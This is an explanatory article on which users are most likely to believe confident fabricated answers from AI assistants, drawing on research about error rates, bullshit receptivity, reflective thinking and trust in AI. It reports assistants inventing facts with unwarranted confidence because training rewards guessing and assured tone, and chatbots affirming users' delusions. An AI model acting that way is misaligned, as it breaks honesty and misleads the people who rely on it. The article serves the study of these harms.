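# Which users are most vulnerable to confident fabricated answers from AI assistants

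## What makes a user vulnerable to a confident fabricated answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose. Many of their answers are right, but some present a false or invented statement as fact, such as a wrong date, a book that nobody wrote, or a rule that lapsed last year. A fabricated answer of this kind, usually called a hallucination, reads just like a true one.

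A fabricated answer does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, and some people are more likely than others to do either. Researchers have studied whether thinking habits, trust in AI, knowledge of the subject, age, schooling, language, and skill with numbers or health information explain the difference. If a few such characteristics identify most of the people harmed, companies can aim protection at those people and testers can recruit them; otherwise, everybody needs much the same protection.

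Chatbots can also strengthen false beliefs that a user already holds. Lucy Osler, whose work appears in University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, studied people with clinically diagnosed delusions whose chatbots affirmed the delusion and built on it. She calls this hallucinating "with" AI. The feeling that a companion shares one's view of the world sustains it. This problem differs from fabricated answers, which start with the assistant and may concern matters on which the user had no view.

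### How a fluent falsehood comes about

Developers train the language model inside an assistant in two stages, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces errors to both. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it gives high probability to similar sentences. The model reproduces spelling and grammar almost without fault because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If the date appears only once in the text, or never, nothing in the surrounding language favours 7 March over 15 June, and either date makes a plausible sentence. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

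They also proved a lower bound on such errors. It compares the model's error rate when it generates text with its error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort true statements from random false ones, in an even mix. Roughly, the first rate is at least twice the second. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

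Developers try to remove such errors in the later stage, post-training, and partly succeed. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more than "I don't know". Developers who tune for these tests get a model that guesses. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest.

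According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training rewards an assured tone whether or not the content is true. The model may still have some usable signal of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their chances of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But training does little to make the model express this uncertainty in the text the user reads.

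Coherence is not a much better guide to accuracy. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an AI research assistant's answer to a question about "BVI noise", a term from the study of rotor blades. The system expanded the initials as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then gave a coherent explanation based on the wrong physics. Someone outside the field would have seen nothing wrong with it.

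### How often assistants are wrong

The AI answers that people meet most often are probably Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, put their reach at over two billion users, some of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the text, and found an overview on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. The start-up Oumi tested the summaries' accuracy for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of hard factual questions. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article.

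Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's score on SimpleQA is within about three points of its score on the smaller, fact-checked version that Google prefers. This answers the objection about errors but not the one about searches, because the fact-checked version has the same kind of questions. So 9% is a fair estimate for hard trivia, but the rate for everyday searches could be much lower.

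The article's estimate of tens of millions of false answers an hour also looks too high. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, but only if every search brings up an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one on 13.7% of the trending queries they tried. At that rate, there would still be nearer 7 million false answers an hour, which is a large number.

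In 2025 OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on. It found at least one major incorrect claim in 11.6% of answers from gpt-5-main, against 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. That measurement is now old, and OpenAI's newer models err less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the model it replaced in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both 2026 comparisons and warns that the resulting rates don't describe everyday use. The results suggest that errors have become less frequent, but they can't be converted into a current error rate.

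Error rates can be much higher on specialised questions. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a deployed finance assistant that looks up documents before answering. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 responses as errors. Closer inspection of 434 of those confirmed 224 as hallucinations, or about 21.9% of all responses if the remaining flagged ones were similar. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. For news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC that found significant issues in 45% of answers. That count includes poor sourcing, so it isn't a rate of false statements.

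Much of what people ask has no factual answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found mostly requests for recommendations, emotional matters and general questions about politics or morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained an error. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the kinds of error are more informative. Numbers were slightly off, or invented book titles were attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes among those offered.

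### From a wrong answer to a harmed person

A wrong answer has several more steps to go before it hurts anyone. For a group of users, over a year say, the expected harm is roughly a product:

**harm = questions asked × share answered wrongly × acceptance rate × share not corrected in time × severity**

The acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that users adopt after seeing them. Severity is the average damage from an adopted wrong answer that nobody corrects before it matters.

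A tenant in Glasgow might ask an assistant how much notice her landlord must give her. Housing rules differ between Scotland and England, and chatbots sometimes get this type of question wrong. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

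Suppose the tenant knows nothing about housing law and believes whatever she reads, so that on acceptance she is about as vulnerable as a person can be. But she asks this sort of question only once in five years, and she mentions that she lives in Scotland, which makes a correct answer more likely. Before acting, she shows the landlord's letter to an adviser at a housing charity, who would spot a mistake, and she could stay in her sister's spare room if things went wrong. Her risk is low on four of the five links, and her expected harm is small. Her neighbour distrusts chatbots and rejects half of what they tell him, but he may well suffer more harm, because he consults one ten times a day, about tax and contracts among other things, and acts within the hour.

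Because the five links multiply, the harm is zero if any link is zero, and it doubles if any one link doubles. For a group, multiplying the five averages gives the right total only if the links vary independently from person to person. If the people who ask most also believe most, the actual harm is larger than the product of the averages.

Correction is the step that depends most on circumstances. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI overview told him that there were no credible reports of a death. According to the Miami Herald, a newspaper headline about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death appeared directly below the overview, so Punwasi could see that something was wrong without being in the habit of checking. Users usually have to look for such evidence themselves, and Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are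 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

Clicking the cited links doesn't always show whether an answer is right, either. In Oumi's February test, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully backed by the pages they cited. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Of its three links, one didn't mention the date, one was vague, and the third gave both years.

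### Doubt and discernment

Acceptance is the easiest link to measure in a laboratory. Researchers show people wrong answers from an AI and count how many they adopt. Adopting wrong answers is called overreliance. Two hypothetical users show a weakness in this count. User A accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. User B is warier and accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Each receives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

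| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 90 | 50 |
| Right answers accepted (of 900) | 855 | 540 |
| Right answers rejected | 45 | 360 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all accepted | 9.5% | 8.5% |

B believes 40 fewer false answers than A but also misses 315 more true ones, nearly eight for each false answer avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if believing a false answer harms B more than about eight times as much as missing a true one, which might be the case for a drug dose but won't be for most questions. Perhaps more surprisingly, the last row shows that false answers make up nearly as large a share of what B believes as of what A believes.

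Both lack discernment, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A third user who accepted 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones would have it. This user would be misled as often as B but would reject only 45 right answers. In an experiment that showed people only wrong answers, this user would look the same as B, since both accept half of them. An experiment has to include right answers too in order to separate discernment from general doubt.

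Whether B's caution is worthwhile also depends on the assistant's accuracy. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, B's caution would avoid 200 falsehoods but lose 175 good answers, and it would start to look sensible. As assistants become more accurate, blanket distrust rejects more good answers for each falsehood it avoids.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a user with expert knowledge of Italian comics who kept testing the model until they caught it in a fabrication. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, got factually correct replies and took them for propaganda. Counting only the falsehoods that users accept would miss the second user's mistake.

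### Traits, states and the size of an effect

Whether people accept a wrong answer depends partly on what psychologists call traits, which last for years. These include numeracy, schooling and, to a fair extent, the habit of checking one's first thought. It also depends on states such as haste, fear and fatigue, which come and go within a day. A careful accountant who is up at three in the morning with a feverish child may accept an answer she would have checked closely at work.

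Identifying vulnerable people in advance depends on whether vulnerability is a stable trait or a temporary state. A questionnaire can detect a trait, but almost anyone can be in a vulnerable state at some point. A single laboratory session can't separate the two. If someone adopts nine wrong answers out of ten on Monday and four out of ten on Thursday, neither score describes that person well. Only repeated testing shows how much of the variation between people is stable.

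Some evidence suggests that whether people catch fabrications can depend on their frame of mind at the time, even when they know the field. The experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* rarely caught invented citations while they were just using the system. One noticed an error because it was in the expert's own name. In a later phase, the researchers primed experts with an inventory of error types, and certain kinds of hallucination were then among the errors they found most often. The inventory gave them a reason to look for errors without adding to their knowledge of the subject.

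A moderator is a trait or condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker. For example, a warning label might cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 30% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 60% to 55% among everyone else. Enjoyment of thinking would then moderate the label's effect, but it wouldn't predict who is vulnerable without a label, since both groups started at 60%. Reports of "who is at risk" sometimes confuse moderators with predictors of vulnerability.

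An odds ratio expresses how strongly a trait goes with an outcome. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. The ratio is the factor by which the odds change, often for each standard deviation of the trait, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely people spread around the average. (About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above it, if scores follow a bell curve.)

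Suppose that a trait has an odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation and that the average person accepts half of all wrong answers. Someone one standard deviation above average would accept 60%. Someone one standard deviation below average, whom the trait marks as safer, would still accept 40%. If the average person already accepts 90%, the same ratio raises the higher scorer's rate only to 93%. An odds ratio of 1.5 therefore represents a much smaller increase than "50% more likely to fall for it".

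## Are people who find nonsense profound also easier for an AI to mislead?

Indirect evidence suggests that people who find nonsense profound are also easier for an AI to mislead, but the link is probably weak. Psychologists call this tendency bullshit receptivity and measure it by asking people to rate how profound grammatical but meaningless sentences are. The name borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for talk that aims to impress without concern for the truth. Fabricated answers from an AI also sound good whether or not they are true, which is a reason to expect high scorers to be more vulnerable. However, no published study appears to have given the scale and wrong chatbot answers to the same people.

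### How the scale works

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took the test sentences for *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* from two websites that string buzzwords together at random, one of which uses words from Deepak Chopra's tweets. A typical item is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Each participant rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and the average was their score. Nothing in the instructions hinted that the sentences might be meaningless.

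The first participants, 279 students at a Canadian university, gave an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Over a quarter averaged more than 3, and fewer than a fifth averaged less than 2. So most of the students saw some depth in the sentences, but to different degrees.

A second study, with 187 American adults, added some of Chopra's vaguer tweets. People who found the tweets profound strongly tended to find the random sentences profound too, with a correlation of .88 between the two sets of ratings. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. The table shows how receptivity correlated with other measures in both studies.

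| Measure | Students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection (puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong) | −.33 | – |
| Avoiding common reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy | −.28 | −.34 |
| Verbal intelligence (a vocabulary test) | −.37 | −.30 |
| Numeracy | −.13 | −.25 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) | – | −.27 |
| Need for cognition (enjoying effortful thinking) | – | −.13, not significant |
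| Faith in intuition | – | .30 |
| Taking metaphors literally ("A rock lives for a long time") | .31 | .45 |
| Religious belief | .27 | .27 |
| Paranormal belief | – | .35 |

These correlations are moderate. A student who scored one standard deviation above the mean on the reflection puzzles would, on average, score a third of a standard deviation below the mean on receptivity. The two measures share about 11% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Many people, both reflective and unreflective, don't fit the pattern.

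Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, combined 46 experiments and found that people more receptive to nonsense did worse on tests of cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability. The experiments had over 13,600 participants, according to Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*. Most of the data came from the United States and Canada. The correlation was somewhat stronger for cognitive reflection than for the other two, but this ranking deserves some caution because many reflection puzzles need arithmetic, so the tests of reflection and numerical ability partly measure the same thing.

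Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024) tested 213 people aged 24 to 78 in *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty*. The older adults did better than the young and middle-aged ones, partly because they had larger vocabularies.

*The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,018 participants, of how receptive people are to empty management jargon. The scale measured something different from simply liking corporate language. People who were more receptive to the jargon made poorer decisions on work-related problems. This is some evidence that receptivity matters outside the questionnaire, but the correlation can't show that admiring jargon causes bad decisions, because weaker reasoning could cause both.

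If receptive users did need protection, asking them wouldn't be a good way to find them. Dolan (2025), in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, describes two Slovak studies, with 596 and 433 adults, by Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues. Participants sorted nonsense from real motivational sayings, then estimated their own score and other people's. Those who did worst overestimated themselves most and tended to think they had done better than other people. Some of this is arithmetic, since a person at the bottom of a test has little room to underestimate, but a company that asked its users whether they are easily fooled would still miss many of the people it was looking for.

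### Accepting too much or missing the vagueness

Pennycook and colleagues proposed two reasons why somebody might find nonsense profound. The first is a general bias toward accepting statements. According to one psychological theory, people must initially believe a sentence to understand it, and doubting it takes further work. Some people may do less of that work, or start with a stronger expectation that whatever they read will mean something. The second reason is a failure to notice vagueness, which leads people to mistake an empty sentence they don't understand for a deep one.

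A bias toward acceptance should raise the ratings of all sentences, but a failure to notice vagueness should raise only the ratings of nonsense. To tell the two apart, the researchers had 114 people in the third study also rate meaningful sentences, both motivational sayings ("A wet person does not fear the rain") and mundane facts ("Newborn babies require constant attention"). The sayings averaged 3.05, the nonsense 2.72 and the mundane facts 1.44.

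The results gave some support to both explanations. People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the sayings highly, with a correlation of .38 in this study and .43 in a fourth study of 232 people. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* cites a correlation of .52 from another sample. Twenty-two of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane facts, and they also rated the nonsense higher than the rest did. These patterns look like a bias toward acceptance.

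People who avoided common reasoning errors rated the nonsense lower (r = −.33), but they did not reliably rate the sayings lower (r = −.12). The researchers measured discernment by subtracting each person's rating of the nonsense from their rating of the sayings, and this score correlated with good reasoning at .23. In the fourth study, the same correlation was only .10, which could easily be chance, and it reached .19 only after the researchers excluded participants who knew of Chopra. The evidence that good reasoners can tell nonsense from the sayings is therefore weaker than the evidence that they rate nonsense lower.

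If people find nonsense profound because they accept statements too readily, they should also adopt more of an AI assistant's answers, right or wrong. If they merely miss vagueness, they should have no special trouble with a fabricated answer, because a wrong date or dose isn't vague.

### From nonsense to false statements

The word "bullshit" can make research on receptivity to nonsense seem more relevant to AI than it is. Dolan (2024), in *Scholars*, reports an argument by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow that "bullshit" is a better name for AI errors than "hallucinations", because language models produce text without regard for its truth. That may well be right, but it concerns how the text is produced, while the receptivity scale concerns how people read sentences that have no clear meaning.

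A careful reader can think about the words in "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" and discover that the sentence is empty. If an assistant gives the wrong maximum dose for a painkiller in a clear, specific sentence, thinking about the words won't reveal the correct dose, but the leaflet in the packet would show that the answer is false.

A scientific version of the scale comes closer to this situation. It asks people to rate the truthfulness of real laws of physics whose key terms have been replaced with random entries from a physics glossary. Among 1,948 Americans, belief in these fake laws correlated at .60 with ordinary bullshit receptivity. But participants could hardly tell fake laws from real ones, rating the fake ones 2.75 out of 5 on average and the real ones 3.01, and those who believed the fake laws also tended to believe the real ones (.62). So when people don't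 know the subject, receptivity seems to be largely a readiness to accept whatever sounds technical. People who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar subject are in much the same position, which is some reason to think the trait carries over to AI answers.

An attempt to reduce receptivity provides contrary evidence. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, describes three studies in which people thought critically about their reasons for a belief and how they would explain them. This lowered their ratings of pseudo-profound sentences but had no effect on belief in scientific nonsense or fake news. So these kinds of error don't all respond to the same remedy, perhaps because trying to explain a vague sentence exposes its emptiness, while a clear but false claim can still seem true after someone explains it.

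More direct evidence comes from false news headlines, which make specific claims, as fabricated answers do. *Who falls for fake news?* (Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports three online surveys of 1,606 people in total. In the first, 402 people judged six false headlines, rated nonsense sentences, solved reflection puzzles and said which names and topics they had heard of, including some that didn't exist. Those who found nonsense profound also rated the false headlines as more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for reflection and for claims to have heard of the invented names and topics. Pennycook and Rand suggest that a single trait underlies all of these tendencies. They call it reflexive open-mindedness, the habit of accepting weak claims without examining them.

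The first survey had no true headlines, so it couldn't separate poor discernment from a general tendency to believe news. The later surveys included true headlines, and people receptive to nonsense were worse at telling them from false ones. But they were also more willing to share both kinds, according to PsyPost's *New findings about why some people fall for fake news*.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, examined this question more thoroughly, using a method from research on perception called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person accepts, and F the share of false ones. Then:

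**discernment = z(H) − z(F)**

**acceptance threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who accepts true and false headlines equally often has a discernment of 0. A person with a low threshold accepts many of both. In the study of political headlines, participants on average accepted 46% of the true ones and 28% of the false ones. This gives a threshold of about 0.3, meaning they tended to reject headlines, and a discernment of about 0.5, meaning they were not very good at telling true ones from false ones.

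*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with COVID-19 headlines and participants from Chilean universities, nearly all of them students. The correlations with bullshit receptivity were similar in all three samples.

| Sample | False claims accepted, on average | Correlation with accepting false claims | Correlation with discernment | Extra false claims accepted per standard deviation of receptivity |
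|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubeny and colleagues, US politics (274 people) | 28% | .29 | −.25 | about 4 points |
| Hubeny and colleagues, COVID-19 vaccines (222 people) | 24% | .24 | −.22 | about 3 points |
| Puebla and colleagues, COVID-19 (634 people) | 9% | .28 | −.21 | about 3 points |

The last column is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the acceptance rate. For politics, that is .29 × 15 percentage points, so someone one standard deviation above average in receptivity would accept about 32% of the false political headlines, compared with 28% for the average person. The odds ratio is about 1.2. The difference is real but too small to predict who will be misled.

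The link with discernment doesn't quite fit either of the original explanations. If receptive people simply accepted everything, they should have had a clearly lower threshold for believing headlines. In the studies by Hubeny and colleagues, the correlation between receptivity and this threshold was −.14 for politics and −.07 for vaccines, and the second could be chance. (The Chilean study did find a clearly lower threshold, with a correlation of −.19.) A failure to notice vagueness can't explain the link either, since the headlines weren't vague. In a further analysis, Hubeny and colleagues found a general factor behind bullshit receptivity, cognitive reflection, belief in conspiracies and willingness to consider opposing evidence. This factor accounted for most of the link with discernment, so the receptivity scale may predict belief in false headlines mainly because it indirectly measures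 careful thinking.

In the Chilean study, students who habitually dismissed what scientists or the government told them tended to accept more false headlines, with correlations of about .28. Puebla and colleagues also made participants hold a five-digit number in mind while they judged half of the headlines. This slowed them down but didn't make them accept more false claims. The result is only weak evidence that stable traits matter more than momentary distraction, because the headlines were so easy for these students that distraction could do little to increase their errors.

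The link may be weaker for AI answers than for headlines. False headlines are often far-fetched. Pennycook and Rand mention one about Donald Trump banning television shows that "promote gay activity", which only 5% of people believed when they first saw it. A reader who stops to think has a good chance of rejecting such a claim. But an invented birthday is as plausible as the real one, so stopping to think helps only if it leads the user to look the date up. Participants in the headline studies also knew they were supposed to judge truth, and half the headlines in the studies by Hubeny and by Puebla were false. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax deadline wants to know the date, and has usually had good answers before.

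### Experiments with AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, came closer to the question, though they didn't use the bullshit scale. Their 238 participants filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. Each participant then read predictions about how they would invest in future, which the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones.

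People found the AI predictions fairly convincing. The estimated validity rating was 5.1 out of 7 for the statistical model's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who got favourable predictions. Unfavourable predictions scored about 1.2 points lower, a larger effect than any trait had. People who believed in the paranormal found the AI more convincing, by about 0.4 points per standard deviation, and so did people with a positive attitude to AI, by about 0.35 points. Neither thinking style, which combined reflection puzzles with need for cognition, nor gullibility had a detectable effect on perceived validity. If anything, analytic thinkers rated the AI predictions as slightly more valid. The gullibility result may not mean much, because participants rated their own gullibility, and did so after judging the predictions.

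The link between paranormal belief and bullshit receptivity doesn't show that receptive people would also have believed the AI, because two traits that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Suppose paranormal belief correlates at .35 with receptivity and at .30 with belief in the AI. If paranormal belief were the only connection between the other two, they would correlate at .35 × .30, or about .11. Without that assumption, their correlation could mathematically be anywhere from about −.79 to nearly 1.

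A prediction about oneself is also an odd substitute for a wrong answer, because nobody can check it at the time. Lee and colleagues compare its appeal to that of horoscopes, in which people take general statements for accurate descriptions of themselves. This makes it more like the pseudo-profound sentences than like a wrong dose. If careful thinkers were no more sceptical even about such predictions, there is little reason to assume that a low receptivity score would protect people from specific errors.

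Experiments that use wrong chatbot answers have measured characteristics other than the tendency to find nonsense profound. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for example, participants who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which gave participants a general questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Scores were a weak and inconsistent predictor in each of the three experiments, but in the combined data, the AI's success rate at persuading people was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of susceptibility. The analysis controlled for whether the AI was arguing for the truth, so this figure measures how easily people were persuaded in general, not how often they fell for falsehoods.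 Most of the effect came from need for cognition, meaning that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. But in the 2015 studies, need for cognition was the only thinking measure that had no significant correlation with bullshit receptivity, and its correlation with belief in the fake laws of physics was close to zero.

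## Does reflective thinking protect people, or does trust in AI matter more?

Trust in AI more consistently predicts who follows wrong answers than any measure of thinking that researchers have tried. Reasoning ability and enjoyment of effortful thinking protect people in some experiments but not in others, probably because thinking exposes an error only when a person could work out the right answer unaided. However, the main experiments measured trust after people had used the AI, so low trust may partly result from catching errors.

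### What the reflection test measures

The puzzles psychologists use to measure reflective thinking usually come from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) describe the best-known one in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*: Someone pays €1.10 for a bat and a ball. If the bat's price is €1.00 higher than the ball's, what is the price of the ball?

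The ball costs 5 cents. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost €1.10 and the two together €1.20.

Adding up the two prices is enough to show that 10 cents is wrong, so psychologists have often taken the test to measure a habit of checking one's first thought. But someone good at algebra may see the right answer immediately, without having to resist the wrong one.

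Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, combined earlier studies to find out what reflection scores have in common with other tests. Their largest analysis included 20,307 people. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in reflection scores, and they found no support for a separate reflection factor. Results were similar for versions of the test with verbal puzzles, so the arithmetic in the usual puzzles can't fully explain the overlap.

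This doesn't fully settle the dispute. A habit of checking could explain part of the other 31%, although some of it must be measurement error because the test is so short. Checking one's work also helps on an intelligence test, so the overlap could partly reflect the same habit. Still, a high score is better evidence that someone reasons well than that they routinely double-check, and a low scorer may need more than advice to slow down.

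### Puzzles with an assistant that was often wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people typed answers to seven reflection puzzles. Those with access to AI could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, about equally often, with a short explanation. Participants could question it as much as they liked or never open the chat.

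In Study 1, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without an assistant. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with the assistant solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles for which they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

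Hubeny and colleagues calculated discernment and acceptance threshold for news headlines. The same formulas give a discernment of about 0.6 here, close to the 0.5 for political headlines, and a threshold of about −1.1, compared with 0.3 for the headlines. So people were about as bad at telling true from false in both cases, but they leaned towards disbelieving headlines and strongly towards believing the assistant.

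Access to the assistant also raised participants' confidence in their answers, which averaged 77% with it and 65% without it. Confidence didn't fall reliably among people who received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Nave's comparison with a calculator, which does the sums while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

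The data don't fully support that description. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, so a participant who thought hard, arrived at 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it would count as surrendering. If the participants who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as the group without an assistant, the published figures imply that they solved about 19% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, instead of 46%. They followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers, but the assistant turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 27 of those cases. In most of the others, they would probably have been wrong without it.

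Relying on the assistant was also quite reasonable. Although half of its answers were wrong, participants who used it solved 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it. If it had been wrong one time in ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 67%.

### Trust, intelligence and need for cognition

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their enjoyment of effortful thinking (need for cognition). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. In Study 1, these measures were at most weakly correlated, with no correlation stronger than .19 in either direction, so trust wasn't just a sign of weaker reasoning.

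The table gives odds ratios per standard deviation of each trait, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Study 2 ratios come from converting the published coefficients.

| Trait | Opened the chat, Study 1 | Followed a wrong answer, Study 1 | Followed any answer, Study 2 | Adopted a wrong answer instead of correcting it, all studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14–2.35) | 3.47 (1.79–6.73) | 2.5 (1.9–3.3) | 4.36 (2.95–6.46) |
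| Fluid intelligence | 0.70, not significant | 0.23 (0.12–0.44) | 1.1, not significant | 0.37 (0.26–0.51) |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45–0.93) | 0.74, not significant | 0.8, not significant | 0.46 (0.33–0.64) |

Trust is the only trait with a clear effect in every column, but its effect wasn't always the largest. In Study 1, fluid intelligence had a slightly larger effect, with an odds ratio of 0.23 (4.3 when inverted) compared with 3.47 for trust.

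Fluid intelligence no longer had an apparent effect in Study 2, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't protect people, because the analysis counted right and wrong advice together. If more intelligent participants followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, the two effects would cancel out. For the same reason, the Study 2 result for trust shows that trusting people followed more advice, right and wrong combined, but not that they were worse at spotting errors.

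In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, opened the chat less often and solved more puzzles when the assistant was wrong (odds ratio 1.86). Once they had opened the chat, however, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers, so much of their advantage may have come from opening it less often.

(Study 1 also measured need for closure, a preference for definite answers. People who scored higher on it followed the assistant more often once they had opened the chat, with an odds ratio of 2.11, but the interval reaches down to 1.05 and their accuracy was no lower. Shaw and Nave didn't use the measure again.)

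The last column pools the experiments and covers only cases in which a participant opened the chat and got a wrong answer. Participants adopted the wrong answer in 73% of these cases and replaced it with the right one in 20%. The column leaves out the remaining 7%, in which they rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong. If the average participant adopts 79% of the wrong answers once that 7% is excluded, someone one standard deviation higher in trust would adopt about 94%, and someone one standard deviation lower about 46%. The figures for people one standard deviation above and below average are 58% and 91% for fluid intelligence, and 63% and 89% for need for cognition. This conversion is rough, but the differences are far larger than the three or four percentage points per standard deviation that bullshit receptivity made for false headlines.

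A second pooled analysis compared how each trait affected accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. For an average participant, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. For people one standard deviation higher in trust, that ratio was 2.81 times as large, or about 45, and for people one standard deviation lower it was about 6. The ratio was smaller for people higher in fluid intelligence (multiplied by 0.69) and in need for cognition (multiplied by 0.83). The accuracy of people who trusted AI more therefore depended more on the assistant's answers, which helps them when those answers are right.

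These results may not identify vulnerable users in advance, for two reasons. First, participants rated their trust at the end. Someone who noticed the assistant getting the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong would naturally report less trust than someone who didn't, even if they started with the same opinion of AI. This may have happened most in Study 3, where some participants learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

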